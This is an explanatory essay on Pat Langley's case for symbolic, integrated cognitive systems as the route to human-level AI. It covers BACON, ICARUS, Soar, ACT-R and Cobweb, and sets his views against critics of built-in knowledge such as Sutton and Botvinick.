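# Pat Langley on human-level AI and what his position implies for AI capabilities

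## What does Langley mean by human-level intelligence, and why does he think AI stopped pursuing it?

Pat Langley is a computer scientist and cognitive scientist who helped establish machine learning, the study of programs that improve with experience, as a research field in the 1980s. He thinks artificial intelligence (AI) has largely given up its original aim of reproducing the full range of human thinking in a computer, and that statistical learning, in which a program fits numerical parameters to many examples, is the wrong way to pursue it. He wants researchers to build single systems that reason, plan, use language and learn using explicit symbolic descriptions of the world.

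Langley directs the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise in Palo Alto, California. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *Pat Langley* credits him with more than 300 papers and some of the first programs for scientific discovery. The best known are the BACON programs, which searched tables of measurements for the laws behind them. ML Anthology's *Langley, Pat* lists the first BACON paper under 1977, one on a version that rediscovered laws of physics under 1979, and one on conservation laws, written with Gary Bradshaw and Herbert Simon, under 1981. In 1986, Langley became founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*.

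Langley has practised the statistical learning he criticizes. Between 1992 and 1999 he published several papers on Bayesian classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories by estimating from past examples how probable each category is. His later work includes ICARUS, a cognitive architecture (a program that embodies a theory of the fixed parts of a mind). In 2012 he founded a second journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*, for researchers who share his aims.

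### What counts as intelligence

In *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, a talk on AI's debt to psychology, Langley says that when people call humans intelligent, they have a particular set of abilities in mind. Humans carry out complex reasoning, such as proving a theorem or solving a physics problem. They draw plausible conclusions from incomplete evidence, as a mechanic does with a faulty car or a detective with a murder. They read stories, hold long conversations, and solve problems that are new to them, such as designing a device or planning a trip. Langley calls these abilities high-level cognition. He excludes recognising familiar objects and skilled movement because dogs and cats can do both.

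Human-level intelligence in Langley's sense requires a range of the listed abilities, so a record score on a single task, however hard, does not establish it. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, separated analytic research, which examines one facet of intelligence mostly in isolation, from synthetic research, which studies how the facets work together. He warned that analytic research alone could produce "idiot savants" that beat people in narrow arenas but never an agent with human breadth. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, drew a similar contrast with expert systems, which match a specialist within one small area.

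In *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, an invited talk at the main American AI conference, Langley (1997) described the field's dream as a complete agent that perceives its surroundings, makes plans, carries them out and communicates. His later definition leaves out perception. He probably thinks a complete agent must perceive and act but owes its intelligence to something else, which would make the two statements consistent.

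The definition also covers only what a system can do. A machine that reasoned, conversed and solved new problems across the human range would meet it, whatever its internal mechanism. The claim that such a machine must work with symbols is a separate, empirical one that needs its own support.

### Symbol structures and heuristic search

Langley takes that further claim from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and were among the founders of AI in the 1950s. He says their insight was that both computers and people "are not number crunchers; they are general symbol manipulators". A symbol structure is an expression made of discrete symbols, such as a rule or a statement that one object supports another. A program can match it against other expressions, take it apart and build it into larger ones.

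As a small example, suppose BACON has the distance *D* of three planets from their sun and the time *P* each takes to orbit it, in convenient units. It also has a few rules of thumb. If two quantities rise together, it tries their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. If a quantity stays the same in every case, it proposes this as a law.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
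|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program forms *D*/*P*. That ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies these and gets *D*³/*P*². This value is 1 for every planet, so the program has arrived at Kepler's third law of planetary motion.

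Each column heading in the table is a symbol structure that the program built from earlier ones. The program reached the last column by heuristic search. Two quantities can yield endlessly many products and ratios, so the program can't try them all and uses the three rules of thumb to choose which to try next. These rules aren't guaranteed to find a law, and they would miss one of a different form. Newell and Simon proposed that people solve problems in the same way, by representing the situation and the possible actions as symbol structures, changing them step by step, and judging whether each result is any good.

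Newell and Simon based the proposal on think-aloud protocols, which record what people say while they solve a problem. With their colleague Cliff Shaw, they wrote programs that implemented such ideas, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver. Langley thinks AI should proceed in the same way, with psychologists observing how people think and researchers turning those observations into mechanisms that they build into machines. He maintains that the field has learned comparatively little from neuroscience beyond low-level perception and action. He also takes from Newell the goal of a unified theory of cognition, a single account of the whole mind.

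The evidence from think-aloud records is biased toward thinking that people can put into words, and it reveals much less about whatever happens too fast to report. Langley acknowledges something close to this in his 2017 paper, noting that the studies behind most cognitive architectures dealt with behaviour lasting seconds to minutes. Newell and Simon's hypothesis is best supported for deliberate, step-by-step problem solving, and it is less certain for activities such as reading a story.

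### The cognitive systems paradigm

By the 2000s Langley had concluded that the name "artificial intelligence" no longer described the aims he cared about. He replaced it with "cognitive systems", a term he borrowed from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. In 2002 two DARPA managers, Ron Brachman and Zachary Lemnios, announced a programme on cognitive systems in an article that service-science.info's *Cognitive Systems* reprints. They wanted computers that could reason, learn from experience and advice, explain their actions and cope with surprises.

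Langley shared only some of DARPA's motives. Brachman and Lemnios worried that software had grown too complex to maintain or defend, and hoped that machines with some understanding of how they work could maintain and defend themselves. They were also optimistic because of faster hardware and new findings about the brain. Langley sees little help for high-level cognition in brain research, and he thinks fast hardware helped draw AI away from pursuing human-level intelligence.

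In 2011 Langley organised a symposium on cognitive systems for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It drew 50 submissions and just over 75 people. He wrote in *Reports of the AAAI 2011 Fall Symposia* (2012) that the field set out to give a computational account of intelligence and to build machines with all the mental abilities people have, but that many researchers had "forgotten or abandoned" these aims. A year after the symposium, he argued in his essay *The Cognitive Systems Paradigm* that work on these aims should have a separate name.

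He distinguishes the paradigm from mainstream AI by five features, though accounts of them differ slightly. Nirenburg and Clark (2017), in *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, summarise the 2012 essay as calling for high-level cognition, structured representations, comprehensive systems, heuristics and openness to insights about human cognition. *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, written by a participant from EIS, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, summarises Langley's symposium talk. It lists the first three features and the link to human cognition, but has "exploratory research" instead of heuristics.

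The first two features restate what Langley means by intelligence and how he thinks it works. The demand for comprehensive systems is his argument for synthetic research, that researchers should build the whole agent because its parts constrain each other. Openness to psychology follows from the history of Newell and Simon. Heuristics and exploratory research are distinct but similar in spirit. Accepting heuristics means giving up proofs that a method always finds the best answer, while exploratory research means trying to get a machine to do something no machine has done, before anyone has a way to score it.

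That freedom makes it hard to tell whether a cognitive system is good, as people at the symposium noticed. The Santa Cruz participant reported that standard problem sets would not do for complete systems, and that a demonstration on a fresh problem was no longer enough either. The participant planned to test a program for the strategy game StarCraft against human players, which measures performance on one task. Langley knew the difficulty. He, Laird, Wray and colleagues offered *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* as only a first step towards discussing it.

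### Why AI changed course

Langley's complaint predates the paradigm. In the 1997 talk, he described how machine learning had changed in ten years. In 1986, most researchers in the field recognised mainly methods that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996, they also accepted neural networks, methods that store past cases, and methods that learn probabilities. Langley called this broadening encouraging.

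The narrowing of tasks troubled Langley. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had done considerable work on learning for language, planning and perception. Now most worked either on simple classification, where a program learns to label examples correctly, or on simple reactive behaviour, where it learns from delayed rewards which action to take next. Specialists in language and vision were using more learning than before, but they too had begun to recast their problems as classification, for instance by training a program to choose the sense of a word from the words around it.

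Langley did not object to learning itself, and he praised work such as CHILL, a program by John Zelle and Raymond Mooney that learned to parse sentences. CHILL started with rules so general that they accepted many ungrammatical sentences. It used correct parses of the training sentences to sort the steps its rules allowed into legal and illegal ones, then learned narrower rules that allowed only the legal steps. Its results were comparable to those of statistical researchers on sentence collections they used, so Langley could point to it at the time as a system that learned symbol structures without performing worse.

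In 2011 he made the argument in an editorial, *The changing science of machine learning* (Langley, 2011), in the journal he had founded, then in its twenty-fifth year. KDnuggets (2011), a news site for data analysts, listed it among the editor's choice articles for the anniversary. The symposium talk that year gave four causes for AI's change of course, and *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines* gives the same four.

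One reason Langley gives is better hardware. Faster processors and larger memories let programs solve limited problems by blind search, trying huge numbers of possibilities with little guidance, or by statistics over large amounts of data. Researchers then have less reason to ask how a person would solve the same problems with far less search or data. Langley also blames an obsession with quantitative metrics, which encourages what he calls "mindless 'bakeoffs'", contests over small gains on established problems. A program that attempts something new has no earlier score to beat and is hard to publish in a field focused on such contests.

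Another cause is formalism, which Langley called "theorem envy" at the symposium. Computer scientists esteem proofs, and it is far easier to prove that a method is optimal on a simple task than on a complex one, so researchers who want guarantees tend to choose simple tasks. The remaining cause is the commercial success of AI products in niches, which drew attention to those niches.

Three of these causes already appeared in a footnote to the 1997 talk, where Langley blamed a public repository of data sets that made experiments on classification very easy, corporate interest in data mining, and the mathematical elegance of a popular technique for learning from rewards. He added hardware later. Two of the trends he came to deplore grew out of practices he had helped to spread. The biography from the Jožef Stefan Institute describes him as an early champion of both experimental studies of machine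 learning and its application to real-world problems.

All four of Langley's causes concern incentives and opportunity, whereas other people who lived through the period put the shortcomings of the symbolic programs first. Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, attributes the change to the success of the new methods. In *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, a talk from February 2026, he says that researchers tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered about a decade ago that training them was much easier and much more successful.

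Langley described the turn in 1997, well before the discovery that Mitchell places about a decade ago, so that discovery cannot have caused it. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, supports this sequence. It reports that the dominant approaches from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, and that neural networks did not at first drive the shift to probabilistic methods. Smaller successes may still have drawn researchers to those methods in the 1990s. Langley's list is a participant's judgement, not a historical study, so we can't use it to separate the effect of those successes from that of fashion or funding.

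Mitchell's contrast between writing programs by hand and training them also doesn't fully apply to Langley. BACON found its laws from data, and CHILL learned its grammar from examples. Langley also wants machines to learn, but by acquiring symbol structures, whereas statistical learning adjusts parameters.

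## How would an integrated system produce human-level intelligence?

A symbol structure such as BACON's *D*³/*P*² needs a program to store it, detect when it is relevant, act on it and build on it. Langley hypothesizes that a single set of memories and processes does this for every task a mind takes on. A cognitive architecture is a detailed proposal about what that set contains.

Langley and colleagues compare a cognitive architecture to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms stay fixed while the occupants change the furniture and appliances. The fixed parts of a mind are its memory stores, the form in which it encodes beliefs and goals, and the processes that use and change them. Its beliefs and knowledge can change, like the furniture. The same architecture can therefore support one agent that drives a car and another that plays solitaire. Designers disagree about how much to build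 into the architecture, and their choice affects what an agent can later learn.

The argument for studying the whole structure at once comes from Newell, who told psychologists in 1973 that "You can't play 20 questions with nature and win". He meant that many small studies, each settling one issue, would not add up to a theory of the mind. An analytic researcher who works only on planning can assume that something else will supply an accurate description of the world and carry out the plan, but a synthetic researcher has to make perception, planning and action work from the same descriptions, which rules out many designs that look fine in isolation. In Langley's architecture, for instance, an agent can pursue only goals that it could recognise as achieved.

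### The recognise-act cycle

Most of these architectures run on a loop that Langley calls the recognise-act cycle, which uses two kinds of memory. Short-term memory holds specific statements that change quickly, such as current beliefs and goals. Long-term memory holds general knowledge that changes slowly and is usually stored as rules with conditions and actions.

Imagine a robot arm facing a stack of three blocks, with C on B and B on A, and a fourth block, D, on the table beside it. The arm's goal is to clear A, that is, to have nothing on top of it. Short-term memory contains the goal, the position of each block, and the facts that C and D are clear and the hand is empty. Long-term memory contains two rules:

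- If *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear and the hand is empty, lift *x* off *y*.
- If *x* is on the table, *x* is clear and the hand is empty, pick up *x*.

The program first matches the rules against short-term memory. Neither rule mentions a particular block, but *x* must stand for the same block throughout a rule. The first rule matches with C as *x* and B as *y*. It doesn't match with B as *x*, because B has something on top of it. The second rule matches with D.

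Two actions are now possible, but the arm can take only one, so the program must choose. ACT-R, an architecture built mainly to model human behaviour, scores each matching rule by multiplying the goal's value by the rule's estimated chance of success, subtracting the rule's expected cost, and adding some random noise. If clearing A is worth 20, and lifting C has a 0.9 chance of helping at a cost of 5, that rule scores 13 before noise. Picking up D, with a 0.2 chance and a cost of 2, scores 2. A symbolic architecture can therefore use numbers to rank symbol structures and help decide which one to use.

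When the arm lifts C, the contents of short-term memory change to show that the hand is no longer empty and B is clear. Different rules match on the next cycle, perhaps one for putting down what the hand is holding, and the loop continues until A is clear. In the studies of human thinking that influenced these designs, a basic mental operation takes 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a few seconds of thought would require dozens of cycles.

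Soar, which Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the 1980s, handles selection differently. When its knowledge does not settle which action to take, Soar sets up a subgoal of making that choice and works on it with the same cycle. If it succeeds, it stores a new rule that summarises the reasoning, and this rule often supplies the answer directly in similar situations later.

### The parts of ICARUS

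Langley's ICARUS stores knowledge for recognising situations separately from knowledge for acting in them. A concept describes a class of situations, and a skill describes how to bring about such a situation. Each complex skill carries the name of the concept it achieves, so the agent can go directly from a goal to the skills that might achieve it.

Four processes work on these structures. Conceptual inference begins with descriptions of visible objects, such as the position and height of each block, and adds the beliefs that follow from them. For example, two blocks with the same horizontal position and touching edges satisfy the concept *on*. The system then uses beliefs about *on* to infer which blocks are *clear*, and uses those beliefs to infer which blocks the hand could lift.

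Skill execution runs in the other direction, looking for a path from the goal down through the hierarchy of skills to an action the agent can take now. It favors the path it was already following, which keeps the agent from switching back and forth. It also returns to any earlier step that an unexpected event has undone.

If no such path exists, the agent falls back on means-ends problem solving, a method that Newell and Simon described in people. It looks for a basic skill whose effect would achieve the goal. If that skill's starting condition doesn't hold, the condition becomes the next goal. If no skill has the right effect, the agent pursues the unmet parts of the goal concept's definition. It acts as soon as any chosen skill becomes usable, before it has a complete plan. This saves memory, but it can lead the agent into a position it can't undo. The agent then restarts the problem and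 avoids the choice that led there.

Skill learning turns each success into a new skill, named after the goal, with the subgoals as its steps. Because the new skill is stored in the same memory used for execution, the agent can use it at once, including as a step in solving a harder problem. In *Learning from Errors by Counterfactual Reasoning in a Unified Cognitive Architecture*, Danielescu, Stracuzzi and colleagues extended ICARUS to learn from mistakes as well. In simulated urban driving, their version acquired a corrective skill from a single bad experience, which then took precedence over the skill that had caused the error.

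### Learning to turn right

In *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, Langley and Choi (2006) had ICARUS drive a car in a simulated city of nine blocks. They gave the agent 41 concepts and 19 basic skills for accelerating, braking and steering, then asked it to reach a destination on another street, which required a right turn.

The agent's goal was an instance of the concept *driving in a segment*, where a segment is a stretch of street. The concept requires the car to be in the segment, in a lane, centred in that lane and aligned with it, with the steering wheel straight. The agent had no skill that would achieve this on the destination street, so it turned to problem solving.

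The unmet part of the concept was being in the right segment. One basic skill, steering for a right turn, would put the car there, but only from an intersection with the car in position to turn. Getting into position required the rightmost lane, and the agent could move into that lane from where it was. The solution was to change lanes, stay centred as far as the intersection, steer right, and then centre and align the car in the new lane. By the end of a typical run, ICARUS had stored five new skills:

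| To achieve this | When this holds | Do these in order |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in a segment | The car is in the segment, wheel straight | Get in lane, centre, align, straighten the wheel |
| Driving in a segment | The wheel is straight | Get into the segment, centre, align, straighten the wheel |
| Being in a segment | A lane is the last on its street | Get into position at the intersection, steer right |
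| Being in position at the intersection | A lane is the last on its street | Get into the rightmost lane, get into position at the intersection |
| Being in the rightmost lane | A lane is the last on its street | Drive in the current segment, in that lane |

The last skill refers back to the concept in the first two. To drive properly on the new street, the car must first drive properly on the current one, so the skill for driving in a segment is recursive, meaning that it calls itself partway through. The recursion stops at the first row, which applies once the car is already in the segment concerned.

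Within a few attempts, the agent did almost no planning on this task. The time it spent executing actions rose slightly, because on early attempts the car had been rolling in the right direction while the agent was still planning. The learned skills also seemed to work on streets with more lanes than the training street.

ICARUS learned from a handful of attempts because much of the work had already been done for it. The simulator supplied lane lines and intersections as labelled objects, and the programmers had defined every concept by hand. ICARUS learned only how to combine abilities it already had, and Langley and Choi acknowledged that human driving knowledge is far more complex.

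They obtained firmer measurements on stacking problems with 5 to 30 blocks, averaged over 200 runs. At 30 blocks, the version with learning solved 99.5 percent of problems in about 12 cycles each, while the version without it solved 83 percent in about 96 cycles. In the card game FreeCell, learning raised the share of harder problems solved from around 50 to about 80 percent. On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the learned skills worked only about half the time. Because every comparison was between ICARUS with and without learning, the results show that learning helps within the architecture, but they can't show that this method is better than statistical learning.

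### Learning to break problems down

ICARUS could learn to clear a block however many blocks were on top of it, but it couldn't learn a general procedure for building a specified tower, because the goals interfere with each other. If A must go on B and B on C, an agent that starts by putting A on B will have to take it off again. Langley and Shrobe (2021), in *Hierarchical Problem Networks for Knowledge-Based Planning*, dealt with this by letting the agent store conditions under which it should not use a piece of knowledge. A rule for stacking one block on another can then forbid the move while the lower block still has to be moved. Their program checks all the unmet goals before choosing which one to break down.

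By then Langley's work on skills had joined a wider line of research on hierarchical task networks, which are collections of methods for splitting a task into smaller tasks. Splitting a task can greatly shorten the search for a solution. If an agent has *b* options at each step and a solution takes *d* steps, it must consider *b*^*d* sequences in the worst case. With 3 options and 12 steps, that is 531,441 sequences. If the agent can divide the problem into three separate parts of 4 steps each, the worst case falls to 3 × 3⁴, or 243. But a bad division can make the search longer, so the agent needs to know which divisions are useful and when.

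Langley's *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, presented at the 2025 AAAI conference, reviews two decades of attempts to make machines learn such methods from sample solutions. It proposes a research agenda but reports no new system or experiment. Langley says a learner has to find the hierarchy in a solution, decide which methods serve the same purpose, and work out the conditions for using each one. ICARUS addressed all three problems in 2006. It took the hierarchy from its own backward reasoning and grouped skills by the goal they achieved. For a skill's conditions, it used either what the skill's first step needed or the parts of the goal that already held.

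Finding conditions remains the weakest of these steps. Existing techniques do well with enough training data, but they learn more slowly than people, who pick up a new skill from a few examples. This is awkward for Langley, because rapid learning is one of the human traits he contrasts with statistical methods. He described a possible remedy from his own 2023 work, a method for proposing conditions from a single case by noting which relations cannot hold at the same time.

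Langley conceded that this kind of learning "has not delivered on its promise". Engineers still write most task hierarchies by hand, partly because planners that need little knowledge have improved so much. Most of the learning systems also depend on correct descriptions of what each action does and on hand-made concepts for describing situations. Researchers have mostly tried them in domains of moderate complexity.

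Some researchers now get part of the missing knowledge from language models. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, for example, builds on a planner that prompts ChatGPT to break down a task. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) describes how to learn planning methods from solutions that a language model produced.

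### How far these systems have reached

Other architectures have supported much larger agents than the ICARUS driver. TacAir-Soar, built on Soar, flies simulated military aircraft in real time and perceives only what a pilot's instruments would show. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) reports that TacAir-Soar's knowledge is divided into more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested over ten deep. Soar has also controlled characters in computer games and modelled how people process sentences.

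Laird (2022) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behaviour, while Soar's mainly wanted to build general agents. ACT-R's record reflects that purpose. Its models have reproduced human reaction times and error rates in memory, attention and problem solving. The architecture was also central to tutoring software widely used in schools, and it has controlled robots that work with people. More recently, Wasta, Wu and Ritter (2025) used it in *CogDriver* to build a model that drives for long periods in a simulation, seeing and steering through simulated eyes and hands.

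*A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) puts the number of architectures at close to several hundred and covers more than 900 practical projects. The architectures have been used for many kinds of tasks, but no single agent has that range. The Soar pilot can't teach algebra, and the ACT-R tutor can't fly, unless someone gives them the knowledge. None of these projects came near human-level intelligence in Langley's sense.

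### The gaps Langley conceded

Adding knowledge might not be enough. In 2017 Langley listed abilities that researchers on architectures had largely neglected, beginning with understanding a story. In his example, John wants a raise, so he tells his boss that he knows where she really was when she told her husband she was working late. Readers recognise this as blackmail, though nobody mentions it, by making assumptions about what the boss wants to hide and what John expects her to do. A standard architecture can represent all of this, but its rules apply only when every condition matches, and most of the conditions are missing from the story. Langley counts reading stories among the abilities that make people intelligent, so this is a serious gap by his own standard.

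Architectures have also been poor at forming new concepts. They are good at combining existing symbols into new responses but have rarely created new symbols for kinds of things they encounter. A 2012 extension of ICARUS defined some new terms, but Langley still listed the problem among the open challenges in his 2025 review.

Langley found little work on creativity, especially on seeing a problem in new terms. In one classic puzzle, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying out arrangements takes a very long time. A solver who thinks about colour can see that the dominoes can't cover the board, because each one covers a black square and a white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. Heuristic search explains how a solver works through the arrangements, but it doesn't readily explain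 how the solver comes to think about colour.

The established architectures also lacked emotion, which Langley linked to metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Simon had argued in 1967 that emotions help direct attention, which would give them a role in choosing among competing mental actions. Disappointment, for example, depends on comparing an outcome with what one had wanted and expected. An agent needs some record of its earlier thoughts to make that comparison, and the architectures had no built-in way to keep one for later inspection.

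The remaining gap concerned personality and the origin of goals. Langley suggested that a personality might consist of rules that generate goals, such as helping people in need or acquiring wealth, together with priorities among those goals. He left open whether adding knowledge to existing architectures could supply all these abilities, but he thought at least some would probably require changes to the architectures.

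## Why does he doubt statistical learning, and how do its defenders answer?

Langley thinks people acquire expertise differently from modern machine learning systems, and that machines that learned as people do would need far less data. In *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, Langley (2022) challenged AI researchers to build such machines. The gauntlet is a list of facts about human learning, drawn from cognitive psychology, that he wants researchers to use as tests for learning systems.

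### The features of human learning

The 2022 conference paper counts seven characteristics. In an abstract for a workshop that September, Langley set out six. A student learning to solve equations can illustrate them:

- What people learn comes in separate pieces. The student knows one thing about expanding brackets and another about subtracting from both sides.
- People combine the pieces as they need them. To solve 2(*x* + 3) = 10, the student expands the brackets, subtracts 6 and divides by 2, without having learned that sequence as a whole.
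- People acquire the pieces one at a time until they cover the subject.
- People learn from each experience as it comes, while they are doing the task. A mistake in one exercise can change how the student does the next.
- Existing knowledge helps people interpret new experiences. A student who understands subtraction can see why a worked example takes 6 from both sides.
- Each piece takes only a few cases to learn.

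Langley attributes the speed of learning to the other features on his list. A student who already understands the rest of the problem needs only a few cases to add one piece. He says only that the pieces are discrete, not what form they take, so the list is less strict than his usual demand for symbol structures.

His two illustrations are mathematics and driving, which people learn effectively. ICARUS learned its right turn in a few attempts, though with hand-made concepts. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan and colleagues (2025) write that people need tens of examples to learn academic tasks such as mathematics, while deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) needs tens of thousands. Their simulated student has separate mechanisms for learning how to work out a step, where to find the numbers for it, and when to take it. They compared it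 with reinforcement learning, which uses a single mechanism to learn from rewards what to do in each situation. They concluded that cooperation among specialised mechanisms explains an essential part of the human advantage. The comparison is less informative about a network that already knows some arithmetic before its first exercise.

Langley's definition of intelligence leaves the mechanism open, so it doesn't require human-like learning. He argues for the gauntlet on practical grounds, because he expects human-like learning to be a better way to acquire expertise than "statistical induction over massive training sets".

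### Cobweb and the language models

The workshop abstract names four systems that run the gauntlet successfully. Cobweb sorts unlabelled cases into a hierarchy of categories. Prodigy learns rules for guiding its search from records of its own planning. SAGE learns relational concepts by drawing analogies between examples, and MIL learns visual categories by reasoning back to hypotheses that would explain its visual input. Langley was more cautious in a talk on the same paper, where he described five systems as passing "most of the gauntlet's obstacles".

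Cobweb, which Douglas Fisher published in 1987, makes it clearer what Langley objects to. Say it has seen a green square and a red circle and has put them in separate categories. When a second green square arrives, Cobweb tries out the places where it could go and scores each by category utility:

*CU* = (1/*n*) Σₖ P(*C*ₖ) [Σ P(*v* | *C*ₖ)² − Σ P(*v*)²]

Here *n* is the number of categories, P(*C*ₖ) is the share of objects in category *k*, and the inner sums run over every value *v* of every attribute, such as green or square. The probabilities are squared because if Cobweb guesses "green" as often as green occurs, with probability *p*, and is right with probability *p*, the expected number of correct guesses is *p*². The formula measures how much the categories improve Cobweb's guesses about an object's features.

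Two of the three objects are green, so without categories Cobweb would guess colour correctly with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. The probability is the same for shape, so the expected number of correct guesses per object is 10/9.

| Where the new green square goes | Correct guesses with categories | Gain over 10/9 | Categories | *CU* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first green square | 2 | 8/9 | 2 | 0.44 |
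| With the red circle | 4/3 | 2/9 | 2 | 0.11 |
| In a category of its own | 2 | 8/9 | 3 | 0.30 |

Cobweb puts the green squares together. Dividing by *n* makes Cobweb less likely to give every object its own category. It can also merge two categories or split one, which makes the order of the examples matter less.

All of this is statistics, yet Langley still holds Cobweb up as an example to follow. He objects to fitting one large set of parameters to an enormous amount of data all at once.

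In *Efficient Induction of Language Models Via Probabilistic Concept Formation*, MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley (2022) raised this objection to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. OpenAI trained it on text amounting to a sizable portion of the internet, and by some estimates the computing cost as much as $12 million. Because developers train such models on all the data together, they can't efficiently add new material later. If they train a network on the new material alone, it often loses what it had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, so they have to retrain it on old and new data together.

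As an alternative, MacLellan and colleagues adapted Cobweb to learn about words from the words around them, and tested three versions on sentences from the Sherlock Holmes stories. They made artificial synonyms by copying sentences five times and relabelling a frequent word in each copy, so that "door" became "door-1", "door-2" and so on. They made artificial homonyms by keeping the frequent word and relabelling the words around it. One version separated the homonyms almost perfectly, another was better at grouping the synonyms, and the third did little better than chance at both.

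The two better versions also learned to recall synonyms from fewer examples than Word2Vec, a neural network method from 2013. MacLellan and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured Cobweb, which could use the target word itself, while Word2Vec had to predict it from the surrounding words. Word2Vec also normally trains on far more text. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (2024), which continues this work, notes the lack of a direct comparison with Word2Vec or other language models on performance or data efficiency. The 2022 tests didn't require Cobweb to write sentences or answer questions, so they don't show that it could replace a model like GPT-3.

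The evidence on forgetting is better. *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes an experiment in which a version of Cobweb and several neural networks learned to recognise one digit and then others. The networks became much worse at recognising the original digit, while Cobweb showed only limited interference. According to the paper, nothing in Cobweb's design guarantees that result.

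### Rats, pigeons and a minor role

In the 2017 paper on architectures, five years before the gauntlet, Langley gave gradual statistical learning "only a minor role in intelligence", partly because of how architectures use it. ACT-R, Soar and others learn statistically mainly to evaluate rules that other processes have already created from a few experiences. Better statistical learning would help such a system choose among its rules but wouldn't give it new ones, so Langley thinks improvements are unlikely to extend what architectures can do. This is reasonable for the systems he describes, but it doesn't apply to a neural network, where adjusting the parameters creates the structure.

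Langley also argues that humans share statistical learning with rats, pigeons and insects, which he does not count as intelligent. But a shared ability can still be essential to intelligence. Rats have memories too, and Langley makes memory stores part of the foundation of every architecture. Statistical learning alone can't explain why people prove theorems and rats don't, but proving theorems may still depend on it. People may also have more of it, or apply it to richer material such as language. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) similarly traces advanced abilities to evolutionary adjustments in learning and in chunking, the grouping of items into larger units.

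Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, point to abundant evidence that model-free learning is pervasive in people. Model-free learning means learning which actions tend to bring good results without building a model of how the world works. This evidence makes it hard to treat such learning as marginal to human behaviour in general, but it doesn't show how much people depend on it when they reason through an unfamiliar problem. Langley's conclusion could still be right, but the comparison with animals gives it little support.

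### Should researchers build knowledge in?

The researchers who argued most directly against approaches like Langley's were answering other people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, doesn't mention Langley in *The Bitter Lesson*. Botvinick and colleagues don't mention him either. They were commenting on a proposal to give machines an early grasp of physics and of other minds.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so Sutton favours search and learning, the two kinds of method that seem to improve indefinitely with more of it.

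Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Most computer-chess researchers were trying to capture human understanding of the game when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Something similar happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a DARPA speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

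Sutton and Langley are describing much the same history, but Sutton sees progress in the reliance on fast hardware that Langley deplores.

How far the lesson applies to Langley depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. The hand-made driving concepts in ICARUS clearly count. Its methods for solving problems and storing the solutions contain nothing about driving, and Sutton too wants agents that can make discoveries for themselves. But Sutton also warns against "building in how we think we think", which comes close to describing a cognitive architecture, since the idea came from think-aloud protocols.

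Sutton's examples were narrow: two board games, speech recognition and computer vision. Langley could have accepted all of them in 2019 without giving up his position. A general method that handled a wide range of reasoning and language tasks would be much harder for him to dismiss.

Botvinick and colleagues worried that researchers couldn't write down models for every domain. They can do it for physics because physicists have already done most of the work, but nobody has a comparable theory of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Botvinick's group still wants some built-in assumptions, but very general ones, with learning supplying the rest. Image-recognition networks, for instance, have a built-in assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture.

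Botvinick and colleagues also answered the criticism that neural networks need too much data. A network by Rezende and colleagues could produce plausible new versions of a handwritten character from one example, but critics objected that it had needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that the hand-built alternative depended on its designer's own "pretraining", a lifetime of experience. ICARUS depended on such experience too, since its driving concepts came from people who could already drive. A comparison that counts the network's earlier training should also count that experience.

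Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues replied to the same proposal in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*. They agreed that people learn quickly by using what they already know, but argued that this knowledge could itself come from general learning. Writing systems, for example, are too recent for evolution to have prepared people specifically for them. They also cited a translation network that had trained on several pairs of languages and could then translate between a pair it had not been trained on. They conceded that, unlike people, most deep networks of the time learned each new task from scratch.

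### Can rules emerge from learning?

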